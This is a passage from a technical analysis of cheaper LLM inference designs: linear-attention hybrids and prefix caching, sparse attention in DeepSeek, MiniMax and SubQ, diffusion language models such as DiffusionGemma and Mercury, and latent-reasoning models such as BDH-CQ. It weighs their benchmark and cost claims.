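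Prefix caching makes such work much cheaper. SemiAnalysis recorded its own coding sessions and found a median of 65 turns per session, with medians of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per turn. According to Kimi, more than 90% of input in coding workloads comes from the cache. At K3's prices, a turn of the median size would cost about 43 cents without caching and 9 cents with 90% of the input cached.

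Full attention suits prefix caching because the KV cache has a separate entry for each token. If two requests share their first 60,000 tokens and then differ, the server can reuse the first 60,000 entries and ignore the rest. A linear layer merges all its tokens into one matrix, and the server cannot recover the matrix at token 60,000 from the matrix at token 100,000. It has to save copies of the matrix as it processes the tokens, without knowing where the next request will diverge.

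With the dimensions of Llama 3 70B and 4 bytes per number for the matrices, one copy of the matrices takes up as much memory as the KV cache for about 1,000 tokens, so saving a copy after every token would take far more memory than a KV cache. The open-source serving program vLLM therefore saves K3's matrices only every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, where the next turn of an agent usually starts. If a request diverges from the earlier text between two saved copies, the server has to process up to 32,000 tokens again.

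Memory use then grows with the conversation. If the server kept a copy from each of 65 turns, the copies would take up as much space as the KV cache for 67,000 tokens, nearly half the cache for a median prompt. The server can discard older copies, but returning to those points then takes more computation.

Scholak goes further but overstates the case in arguing that the savings in memory and computation vanish once a server caches the prefix. With caching, neither design has to reread the old prompt, but a full-attention layer still has to reread its whole KV cache for every new token. K3 does this in 24 layers instead of 93.

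Cache memory can still run out in a hybrid. In tests by SemiAnalysis on a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips, K3's parameters left room for 3.25 million tokens of cache. Throughput stopped rising once more than eight sessions ran at once. The server began to discard caches before it could reuse them, and the cache hit rate fell below 10%, although 95% was possible in theory.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

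MiniMax, another Chinese developer, adopted linear attention before Moonshot did and then gave it up. Its model MiniMax-Text-01 mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, an older kind of linear attention that lacks the delta rule. Its successor M2, released in October 2025 with 230 billion parameters, has full attention in all 62 layers.

The decision rested partly on quality. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's hybrids appeared to match full attention on standard benchmarks during the development of MiniMax-Text-01. At a larger scale, though, they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts to reach an answer. Sun, MiniMax's head of pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the team designed a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention.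 But the researchers didn't know whether the test would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses they hadn't looked for. Finding out would have been expensive, because harder tasks need far more computing before a difference becomes statistically clear.

Software was the other obstacle. Linear attention lost more accuracy than full attention when both used numbers with fewer bits. Programs for serving it also lacked good support for prefix caching and for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Sun considered all these problems solvable. Moonshot has since contributed prefix caching for KDA to vLLM, and a draft model for speculative decoding came out with K3's weights. But on one type of server, SemiAnalysis could not use that draft model with the method needed to split K3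 across several machines.

For M2, MiniMax also tried saving computation by limiting some of the attention to a sliding window of recent tokens. It made this change to models partly trained with full attention, then trained them on hundreds of billions to trillions more tokens. On two RULER tests at 32,000 tokens, a windowed version and the full-attention model both scored 99.0. At 128,000 tokens, the windowed version scored 72.0 on finding the most common words in a long list, compared with 90.0 for full attention, and 93.0 on retrieving several hidden items, compared with 99.0.

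Results on short tasks were more mixed. Raschka notes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that, after fine-tuning, the windowed model did better on an instruction-following test and two agent evaluations, while the full-attention model did better on several others, including the programming test SWE-bench Verified.

The drop from 90.0 to 72.0 is a serious concern for sliding windows, but it is poor evidence against linear attention, because linear layers keep a compressed record of the distant tokens that windows discard. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that the share of full attention had no clear effect on this kind of word-counting task in small linear hybrids. MiniMax's model also did not have windows from the beginning, which may have lowered its score. Sun found that attention heads specialised in retrieving earlier text emerge early in pretraining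 and change little in later training. A model that has windows from the start might develop those heads elsewhere.

MiniMax's experience with multi-hop reasoning is harder to dismiss, because it concerned an actual linear hybrid. Scholak reads the company's account as a judgement about what was ready for production in 2025, which fits Sun's conclusion that efficient attention still needed work. Kimi Linear appeared a few days later, and Scholak welcomed it but noted that M2 was about five times as large. K3 has 12 times as many parameters as M2, so the objection about size no longer holds. Its high scores on long agent tasks also make it unlikely that every linear hybrid has a severe weakness in reasoning.

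A smaller weakness could still exist, since better data or larger size might compensate for it. MiniMax's hybrids looked fine on the tests of the time until the company scaled them up, so Kimi Linear's results at 48 billion parameters do not settle the question either. MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again, using sparse attention in its newer model M3.

### Converting a trained transformer

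A developer switching to a hybrid may have to discard most of an existing model. The Korean model Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters, and linear attention helped extend its usable context from 128,000 to a million tokens. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), only about 2.3% of the model's parameters could come from its predecessor, and the developers had to train the rest.

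Conversion is a cheaper route. It replaces most of the attention layers in a finished transformer and keeps nearly everything else, including the feed-forward blocks. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Add a linear-attention branch beside every attention layer and train it to imitate that layer's output. The original parameters stay fixed.
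2. Decide which layers should keep full attention.
3. Train the resulting hybrid to reproduce the original model's probabilities for the next token, a method known as distillation.
4. Train it further on long texts.

The second step is difficult because layers affect one another. Two layers may do a similar job, so the model can spare either but not both. Testing every combination is impractical because a model with 36 layers has about 94 million ways to choose the nine that keep full attention.

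Lan and colleagues turn the choice into a small training problem. Each layer gets a gate α between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

α × (full-attention output) + (1 − α) × (linear-attention output).

Every gate starts at 1, which gives the original transformer. Training then adjusts only the gates, using long documents with hidden passkeys that the model has to repeat. It minimises the difference between the model's internal vectors and the original's, plus 0.1 times the sum of the gates. The second term pushes every gate towards 0, so a gate stays high only where linear attention would change the result noticeably. The layers with the highest gates keep full attention. This search uses 20 million tokens, compared with 234 million to 50 billion for earlier methods that test or train alternatives.

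Complete conversions vary much more in cost. Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*, compiled the following figures:

| Method | Training tokens | Largest model | Longest text tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liger | 20 million | 8 billion parameters | None |
| LoLCATs | 40 million (for an 8-billion model) | 405 billion | 8K |
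| LAWCAT | 94 million | 7 billion | 22K |
| HALO | 2.3 billion | 8 billion | 256K |
| SUPRA | 20 billion | 7 billion | 16K |
| Jet-Nemotron | 600 billion | 4 billion | 64K |

By comparison, MiniMax pretrained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens. The conversion in the table that used the most tokens was trained on about 2% as many, though for a much smaller model.

The cheapest methods have a weak record on recall. LoLCATs converted a model of 405 billion parameters, but its only long-text test used an 8-billion-parameter model, which had to find a passkey among 8,000 tokens. That model failed unless its conversion had included training on the same task. The methods in the table with good results on much longer texts have only been applied to models of up to 8 billion parameters. MiniMax's windowed models also give reason for caution, because trillions of tokens of extra training did not restore the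 performance they had lost at 128,000 tokens.

Jet-Nemotron, from NVIDIA, is a more thorough conversion at small scale. During training, NVIDIA switched each layer at random between full attention, a sliding window and linear attention, and then searched for the best arrangement. The 4-billion-parameter version kept full attention in 3 of its 36 layers. Reported speed-ups depend heavily on the model chosen for comparison. The 2-billion version decodes 12 times as fast as its own base model at 64,000 tokens, according to Batista and colleagues, while Scholak quotes a 47-fold speed-up over Qwen3-1.7B, a different transformer.

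### How much full attention to keep

The proportion of full attention in a hybrid can vary widely without much effect on next-token prediction. For Kimi Linear, Moonshot trained small versions with several ratios and measured their perplexity (lower is better) on new text. Full attention in every layer gave 5.77. One linear layer for each full-attention layer gave 5.66, three gave 5.65, seven gave 5.70 and fifteen gave 5.82. The best hybrid was about 2% better than the pure transformer, and the one with the least full attention was about 1% worse.

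In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, models with a higher share of full attention were better at retrieving single facts and answering questions about long texts, but language modelling hardly changed. The best hybrids scored about the same as a transformer on RULER overall. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 44.0% and the transformer averaged 42.3%.

*Request-Adaptive Execution for Efficient Hybrid LLM Inference* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with state-space layers in models of 3 billion parameters. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model without attention needed the least computation but was much less accurate, and several hybrids beat both it and the attention-only model. The best ratio was six state-space layers per attention layer for the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and one to one for summarising medical papers. Moving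 from one to twelve state-space layers per attention layer raised the speed from 24 to 87 tokens per second.

The researchers propose a system that chooses between the two kinds of layer for each request, partly because the best ratio differed between groups of ARC-Challenge questions. But each group had only 100 questions, so chance alone could easily move a score by five percentage points.

Most large hybrids use full attention in about a quarter of their layers, which is the median share that *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* gives for seven hybrids from 2026. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, for example, uses it in 16 of 64 layers. Jamba and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H use a different kind of linear layer, combining attention with state-space layers. Developers may have settled on a quarter partly by copying designs that worked, so their agreement is limited evidence that this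 share is the best one.

Models with no attention at all have not had a comparable test. Those that Batista and colleagues list, including Mamba and RWKV, have at most 14 billion parameters.

Full attention in even a quarter of the layers slows decoding considerably on very long texts. Batista and colleagues restricted the full-attention layers of trained hybrids to selected tokens, without retraining the models. At 256,000 tokens, this made Ornith-1.0, a hybrid with 397 billion parameters, decode 2.06 times as fast, so its full-attention layers, 15 of 60, must have taken up more than half of the decoding time at that length. At 64,000 tokens, the model decoded only 1.16 times as fast.

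Moonshot has since changed these layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on November 4, 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the new model keeps K3's 69 KDA layers, but the other 24 now use sparse attention, in which each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier ones. K3.1 Pro therefore has no layer in which a token attends to the whole of a long text.

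## Is it enough to make attention sparse instead of replacing it?

The sparse attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a separate line of research, which keeps the transformer and its KV cache. In full attention, the softmax usually gives most earlier tokens almost no weight, so leaving them out should change the output little. The hard part is finding the tokens that matter without first comparing the current token with every earlier one. Several recent large models learn which tokens to select.

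### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) in September 2025, in an experimental version of its model V3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes three steps, which every layer repeats for each token:

1. A small component called the lightning indexer scores all earlier tokens.
2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. Ordinary softmax attention runs on the keys and values of those tokens.

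The indexer's score for an earlier token *s* is

Iₛ = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ·kₛ),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each indexer head *j* has its own query and weight, both computed from the current token. The earlier token supplies one short key that all the heads share. The indexer can also work with 8-bit numbers, which makes it faster.

DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate full attention, because ordinary training cannot teach it what to select. A token is either in the top 2,048 or not, and small changes to the indexer's parameters usually don't alter which tokens are selected. The company took its finished model V3.1-Terminus, froze everything except the new indexer, and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens until its scores resembled the model's attention weights. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

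### What the indexer costs

The indexer still has to score every earlier token for each new one, so total work still grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt of 128,000 tokens requires about 8.2 billion scores per layer, and one of 256,000 tokens requires four times as many. The number of comparisons in the attention step only doubles, from about 262 million to 524 million.

DSA saves computation because a score is much cheaper than a full comparison. V3.2's indexer has 64 heads with keys of 128 numbers, so one score takes about 16,400 FLOPs. The main attention has 128 heads, each using 576 numbers for the comparison and 512 for the value, and takes about 279,000 FLOPs per earlier token. To write one new token, a single layer needs the following:

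| FLOPs per layer | After 128,000 tokens | After 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 35.7 billion | 279 billion |
| DSA, indexer | 2.1 billion | 16.4 billion |
| DSA, attention to 2,048 tokens | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Saving with DSA | 13-fold | 16-fold |

The saving in this calculation cannot exceed 17-fold, however long the text, because a comparison takes 17 times as much computation as a score. The saving is smaller in prefill, where full attention can do the same calculation in a form that needs less computation. DSA also reads less memory during decoding. At 128,000 tokens, a layer reads all the short indexer keys but only 2,048 full cache entries, which together contain about a quarter as many numbers as full attention reads.

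On long texts, the indexer becomes the main computational load. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues calculate in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that it does more arithmetic than the attention step once a prompt exceeds about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as much at a million. They work for a competitor, Subquadratic, and FLOP counts overstate the problem somewhat because each of the indexer's operations takes fewer resources. But *SparDA* (2026) found a similar pattern in measured times for another sparse model, with 8 billion parameters. During prefill at 128K tokens, selection took about as long as attention.

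Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the computation needed for selection. *IndexCache* (2026) reuses one layer's selection in other layers, and *AttentionIndex* (2026) speeds up the search with an approximate index. Millidge (2026), in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, goes further by slowing the growth in computation as the text gets longer. The method arranges summaries of the keys in a tree, and the search for each query starts at the top and follows only the most promising branches. The computation per query therefore depends on the tree's depth, which grows more slowly than the text. Millidge added this method to existing models with about a billion tokens of training and reports that they kept their performance. The calculated advantage over other methods is greatest beyond a million tokens.

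### Effects on quality and price

DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality when it compared V3.2-Exp with V3.1-Terminus. Users of the comparison site ChatbotArena rated the two about equally, and V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents. However, V3.2-Exp was also trained on the extra 944 billion tokens, which could have hidden a small loss.

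DSA allowed DeepSeek to roughly halve its prices, according to Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?*. This is much less than the 13-fold saving in the table, but the table covers only attention on long texts.

### Compression in DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's next model, V4, shortens the list of tokens before searching it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer, which alternate through most of the model:

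- **Compressed sparse attention** merges every 4 tokens into one cache entry. An indexer then selects 1,024 entries in the larger model, V4-Pro.
- **Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries.

Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens in uncompressed form. At a million tokens, the sparse layers choose from 250,000 entries, while the heavily compressed layers read only about 7,800. The work in both still grows with the square of the length, but with a much smaller constant.

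At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOPs per token that V3.2 does and 10% of the KV cache, although it uses more parameters per token. The cache is about 2% of the size it would be with a common form of grouped-query attention. Compression provides most of this memory saving but reduces precision, because beyond the latest 128 tokens V4 can retrieve only a blend of neighbouring tokens. DeepSeek reports better long-text scores for V4 than for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it did not publish a version of V4 with full attention, so the effect of the blending is hard to isolate.

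### MiniMax M3

MiniMax, which had returned to full attention for M2, adopted sparse attention in M3 in June 2026. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method than DeepSeek's. The method divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives each block the score of its best-matching token. Each group of attention heads then reads the 16 best blocks, or 2,048 tokens, always including the current token's block. Blocks suit GPUs because the tokens in a block are next to one another in memory.

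The indexer has only 4 heads. The method reduces attention arithmetic 16-fold at 128K tokens, where selection and attention require the same amount of arithmetic, and 28-fold at a million, according to the paper's formula. The measured gains at a million tokens were smaller, 14.2-fold in prefill and 7.6-fold in decoding, because selecting and gathering blocks takes time. These figures come from a test model. For M3 itself, MiniMax reports 9.7 times faster prefill, 15.6 times faster decoding and about one twentieth of the attention computation at a million tokens.

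The test model is useful because it was compared with a full-attention control. MiniMax trained three versions, each with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
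|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128K tokens and the full-attention model scored 72.0. The converted model was 1.4 points worse at counting words across the text and 2.1 points worse at ranking and using retrieved documents, but 2.2 points better at finding several hidden items. This is stronger evidence than Kimi Linear provided for hybrids, since the models had more than twice as many parameters and were trained on about twice as much data. It doesn't show whether sparse attention also matches full attention in larger models, because M3 has no published full-attention version to compare it with.

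### SubQ and linear selection

Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami, says it has removed the quadratic step. According to Ramirez and colleagues, the computation for both selection and attention in its SubQ models grows in proportion to the text's length. Selection would then take the same amount of computation per token however long the text, so the model could not score every earlier token as DSA does. It would need another way to find good candidates. The company has not published its method.

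SubQ attends to 0.13% of token pairs at 12 million tokens and needs 64.5 times less attention arithmetic than full attention at one million. Both numbers are consistent with a fixed budget of about 16,000 tokens per query, eight times as many as in V3.2. But the report's comparison with DSA lists exactly the same FLOPs for SubQ's method as for DSA's attention step alone at every length, which leaves no FLOPs for selecting tokens.

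Timing tests offer better support. *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) reports the speed of SubQ's attention, measured for Appen, a data company that Subquadratic had hired. When the text grew 8-fold, from 128K to a million tokens, the time rose 7.95-fold. DSA's arithmetic would have risen about 43-fold, by Ramirez and colleagues' figures. If the timing included all of the selection step, it is good evidence for linear growth up to a million tokens. The reported 56-fold speed advantage over full attention is less informative, because the comparison used FlashAttention-2, a program from 2023 that newer versions outperform on recent chips.

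The evidence on quality at extreme lengths is thinner. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026), written for Appen, reports 98% accuracy at both 6 and 12 million tokens. Each score comes from 50 attempts to find a single hidden item, so the model failed once at each length, and the true success rate could be as low as 89%. The scores are also for a "nano" variant, not the model that scored 100% at one and two million tokens. Finding one item is weak evidence of the ability to reason over a long text. In Appen's earlier tests, SubQ always found a single hidden item at 128K tokens but scored only 68% on the hardest task with several similar keys.

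Subquadratic made SubQ by taking an existing open-weight model, replacing its attention and training it on roughly a trillion more tokens, according to the company's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026). SubQ's scores in coding and science may therefore largely reflect the original model, which the report does not name. Starting from an existing model doesn't count against the efficiency claim, since DeepSeek did the same to make V3.2.

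The company's newest model, SubQ Savant, accepts 4 million tokens. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a score of 92.6% at that length on RULER, a harder test than finding one item. Savant takes 10.3 seconds to produce its first token after a million tokens of input and 45 seconds after 4 million, so the delay grows only slightly faster than the input. These are the company's own measurements. A convincing test would compare full attention, DSA and SubQ's method in the same base model, on questions whose evidence is spread over several million tokens.

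### Sparse attention compared with hybrids

Sparse attention saves computation but usually still stores data for every past token. DSA adds to the cache, because each layer keeps 128 numbers per token for the indexer on top of the 576 for attention. A hybrid like K3 has the advantage in memory, because most of its layers have no cache that grows with the text. V4 is sparse and also has a small cache, but only because it compresses the entries.

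Sparse attention is better than linear layers at exact recall. If the indexer skips a token, the token stays in the cache and a later query can retrieve it, whereas a linear layer may have permanently overwritten it. Sparse attention is weaker when evidence is spread thinly over a long text, as with the word counts in MiniMax's test, because 2,048 tokens may not cover enough of it. The full-attention layers of a hybrid can still attend to every token.

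Plain sparse attention also needs fewer changes to serving software. It requires new GPU programs to select entries, but the cache still has separate entries for each token or block, so prefix caching works much as before. Caching is more complicated in V4 because its uncompressed recent tokens would take up about eight times as much storage as the compressed entries if the server saved them for the whole text. DeepSeek can instead save them at intervals, much as servers do with K3's matrices, or discard them and recompute about 7,800 tokens when a request resumes.

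Neither approach has become standard among open models. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 use sparse attention, while Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 are linear hybrids. Tan and colleagues examined 59 releases from 14 model families up to September 2026 and found that designs were becoming more varied.

Developers can also combine the two approaches, as Moonshot did in K3.1 Pro. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) added sparse attention to the full-attention layers of two Qwen3.5 models without retraining them. At a million tokens, prefill became about 3 times as fast and decoding 2.3 to 2.9 times as fast. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed close to its original accuracy on long-text tests, but the 4-billion-parameter model became noticeably worse at finding the right item among several similar ones.

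## Are models cheaper if they write in parallel or reason without words?

Linear and sparse attention reduce the work in each decoding step, but the model still needs one step for every token it writes. Two other approaches try to reduce the number of steps. Diffusion language models write many tokens in each pass, and latent-reasoning models work on a problem in their internal vectors instead of writing out intermediate reasoning. Companies already sell diffusion language models, but the best-known latent-reasoning models mainly solve puzzles.

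### How a diffusion language model works

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the tokens before it. A diffusion model learns to repair a damaged text. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe the most common open version, masked diffusion. For each training text, the software picks a number *t* between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability *t*. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides, and training minimises

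(1/t) × Σ −log p(hidden token | visible text).

The sum covers the hidden tokens. Dividing by *t* stops heavily masked texts from dominating just because they have more tokens to predict.

To write text, the model starts with every position masked and predicts all of them at once. The software keeps the most confident predictions and runs the model again with those tokens filled in.

Tokens chosen in the same pass can clash, because the model picks each one independently of the others. Suppose "she sells" and "they sell" are equally likely. Choosing the two words independently gives "she sell" or "they sells" half the time. Basic masked diffusion never revisits a token, so the mistake stays. Some newer models mask a few tokens again and predict them again.

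Google's DiffusionGemma starts from 256 random tokens instead of masks. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), each pass accepts the most certain predictions first, until their combined uncertainty reaches a limit, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. The model stops when its predictions are confident and no longer change, which takes about 12 passes on average.

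Diffusion models let later words influence earlier ones. Google asked two models to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning. The autoregressive Gemma 4 began with −1 and corrected itself after doing the calculation. DiffusionGemma also leaned towards −1 in its first pass, but revised the answer to the correct −25 while filling in the working.

### When writing in parallel saves time

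A diffusion model is faster if the extra tokens per pass outweigh the longer time each pass takes:

speed-up = tokens per pass ÷ (time of a diffusion pass ÷ time of an ordinary pass).

When serving one user on an NVIDIA H100, DiffusionGemma finishes an average of 19.7 tokens per pass. Each pass takes 13.6 milliseconds, about 2.8 times as long as in Gemma 4, the model Google converted to make it. DiffusionGemma therefore generates 1,456 tokens per second, 7.1 times as many as Gemma 4's 204. Speculative decoding raises Gemma 4's speed to 303 tokens per second, which makes DiffusionGemma 4.8 times as fast.

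DiffusionGemma gains speed by using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. It processes 256 positions for every 19.7 tokens it finishes, so it does about 13 times as much parameter arithmetic per token as ordinary decoding. With one user, the extra arithmetic adds little time because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The memory saving is modest in the expert blocks. A block of 256 positions uses about 84 experts per layer, compared with 8 for a single token, so DiffusionGemma reads about half as much expert data per finished token as Gemma 4.

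Batching uses the same idle arithmetic units to serve other customers. In a dense model, arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters at about 240 tokens, so one user's block of 256 would already leave no spare arithmetic capacity. DiffusionGemma has more to spare because each of its 128 experts receives only 16 of the 256 tokens on average. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 began to produce more total text than DiffusionGemma at around 32 simultaneous requests. Google had not yet tuned DiffusionGemma's software for large batches, so that number could change. But a busy provider might still pay more per token for parallel writing, even though each customer gets an answer sooner.

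Reusing earlier computation is also harder. In the original form of masked diffusion, each token attends to the text on both sides, so filling in one token changes the keys and values of the others. The model therefore has to process the entire text again in every pass. Writing 1,000 tokens in 100 passes would require processing 100,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for an autoregressive model with a KV cache.

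Block diffusion fixes most of this by finishing one block before starting the next. The model can cache a finished block's keys and values, so it repeatedly processes only the current block. Diffusion may have an advantage on long texts, because DiffusionGemma reads the cache once per pass, or about once for every 20 tokens, while Gemma 4 without speculative decoding reads it for every token. Cache reading can dominate on a busy server, as section one showed. Google mentions this possible advantage but has not measured it under realistic traffic.

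### Speed and quality of current systems

DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, and comparing its scores in the two modes helps show where it loses quality. The model could reason before answering in all the tests reported below.

| Test | DiffusionGemma, in parallel | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
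| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Tau2 Retail (agent tasks) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| Average tokens written | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |

On AIME, the converted model loses about 4 of the 19 points even when it writes in the usual way, and the other 15 only when it writes in parallel. In coding, most of the loss comes from the conversion. DiffusionGemma also writes shorter answers, which saves time but may lower its scores. At the speeds above, an answer of average length takes less than 3 seconds, compared with 24 for Gemma 4 with speculative decoding.

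The open LLaDA models finish fewer tokens per pass. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes converting autoregressive models with up to 100 billion parameters into diffusion models. In the benchmarks in *LLaDA2.1* (2026), the successor averaged 73.5 in its quality mode, at 3.6 tokens per pass, and 72.3 in its speed mode, at 5.9 tokens per pass. The autoregressive models Qwen3-30B-A3B and Ling-flash-2.0 averaged 73.1 and 71.5. LLaDA therefore matched the baselines chosen for the comparison, but those were not leading models even then.

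Inception, the start-up behind the Mercury models, has the strongest commercial results. In Google's tests, its February 2026 model, Mercury 2, scored 91.7 on AIME and 79.4 on LiveCodeBench, slightly more than Gemma 4. Models that write in parallel can evidently score well in mathematics and coding, although Inception has not disclosed Mercury 2's size.

Independent tests of its successor were less favourable. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5* gives the model 12 points on the Intelligence Index, just below the median of 13 for models in its price range. Artificial Analysis measured a speed of 770 tokens per second, about seven times the median of 109 but well below the 1,107 in Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*.

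Mercury 3 followed on October 19, 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1. In the company's own tests, it writes 1,068 tokens per second, and it outperforms the small models GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic while running 4 to 8 times as fast.

The price advantage looks smaller than the speed advantage. Mercury 3 costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, with a 50% discount at launch. Hiner (2026) notes in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* that the discounted input price matches those of its OpenAI and Anthropic rivals. Prices also reflect margins, but one would expect this pattern if diffusion mainly speeds up each answer and saves less on a full server. The speed is still valuable in voice assistants, where a few seconds' wait can spoil a conversation.

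Diffusion models may also take more computation to train. Some studies found that they need 16 times as much as autoregressive models to reach the same perplexity, though Kuleshov and colleagues note that later work has improved efficiency. One likely reason is that a masked model learns only from the hidden tokens, on average half of the total, and has to fill gaps in any position. Converting an existing autoregressive model avoids much of this computation. Google made DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4 using less than 10% as many tokens as it took to train the original, but the original had to be trained first.

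Kuleshov (who also works on Mercury) and his colleagues expect faster writing to help with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates huge numbers of practice answers. This is plausible, but developers can generate those answers in large batches, which reduces diffusion's advantage. According to the survey, nobody has yet trained a diffusion model with as many parameters, as much data and as much computation as the leading autoregressive models.

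### Replacing written reasoning with internal updates

Reasoning models usually write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. Each token in that chain requires another pass through the model and takes up space in the KV cache, but carries little information. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, as in DiffusionGemma, a token can convey at most 18 bits, far less than the vector from which the model computed it.

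A latent-reasoning model feeds its vectors back through the same layers several times and turns only the final result into an answer. In principle, the vectors can hold several partial solutions at once. Memory use need not grow with the number of rounds, but each round still takes arithmetic and can't start until the previous one finishes. The method therefore saves computation only if the model needs fewer rounds than the number of tokens it would otherwise write, or if each round takes less computation than writing a token.

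Neither latent reasoning nor diffusion requires a new kind of layer. DiffusionGemma has the same transformer layers as Gemma 4, and many latent-reasoning models are transformers that run a block of layers repeatedly. These models differ from standard transformers mostly in how they use the layers, so calling them "post-transformer" can be misleading.

Two small models from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), brought attention to latent reasoning with strong results on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Both models repeatedly update an internal state together with a draft answer. They also achieved strong results on Sudoku and mazes.

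The ARC scores of HRM and TRM depended on extra training and voting as well as repeated updates. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, drawing on an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. Developers trained the models on many altered versions of the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles and gave each version its own learned label. The final answer came from a vote across the versions. A model therefore needed more training before it could attempt a new puzzle, which helps explain why the foundation lists costs of $1.48 per puzzle for HRM and $1.76 for TRM. Engdahl and colleagues work on a rival system, so they have an interest in stressing this limitation.

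### Pathway's BDH-CQ

The rival system is BDH-CQ, which the start-up Pathway presented in August 2026. It builds on the company's Dragon Hatchling design of 2025, which combines linear attention with sparse, positive activations loosely inspired by the brain. BDH-CQ reads a puzzle's worked examples one after another and updates a memory S, without changing any parameters. It then solves the new grid *x* in a separate workspace H:

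H₀ = E(x, S),  Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S),  answer = G(H_R).

E encodes the new grid, F repeats the same update R times, and G decodes the final state into an output grid. Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret.

BDH-CQ, which has 150 million parameters, solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles (29.5%) with two attempts at each. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on an NVIDIA H200, which costs $0.0007 at a rental price of $3 per hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, set to low reasoning effort, solved 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle, 57 times BDH-CQ's cost. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduced the difference to about 11 times.

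Even the lower ratio may be too favourable to BDH-CQ. Elsewhere in their paper, Engdahl and colleagues give a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for a run with the same score. By that figure, Luna would cost only about three times as much as BDH-CQ. The comparison also sets Pathway's estimated hardware cost against OpenAI's retail price, which has to cover much more than the computing time for each request.

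The score has better support. Researchers from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced it without access to the model's parameters, although they are also co-authors of the paper. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the original transformer paper, says in Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* that he replicated it too.

### Does the saving extend to general models?

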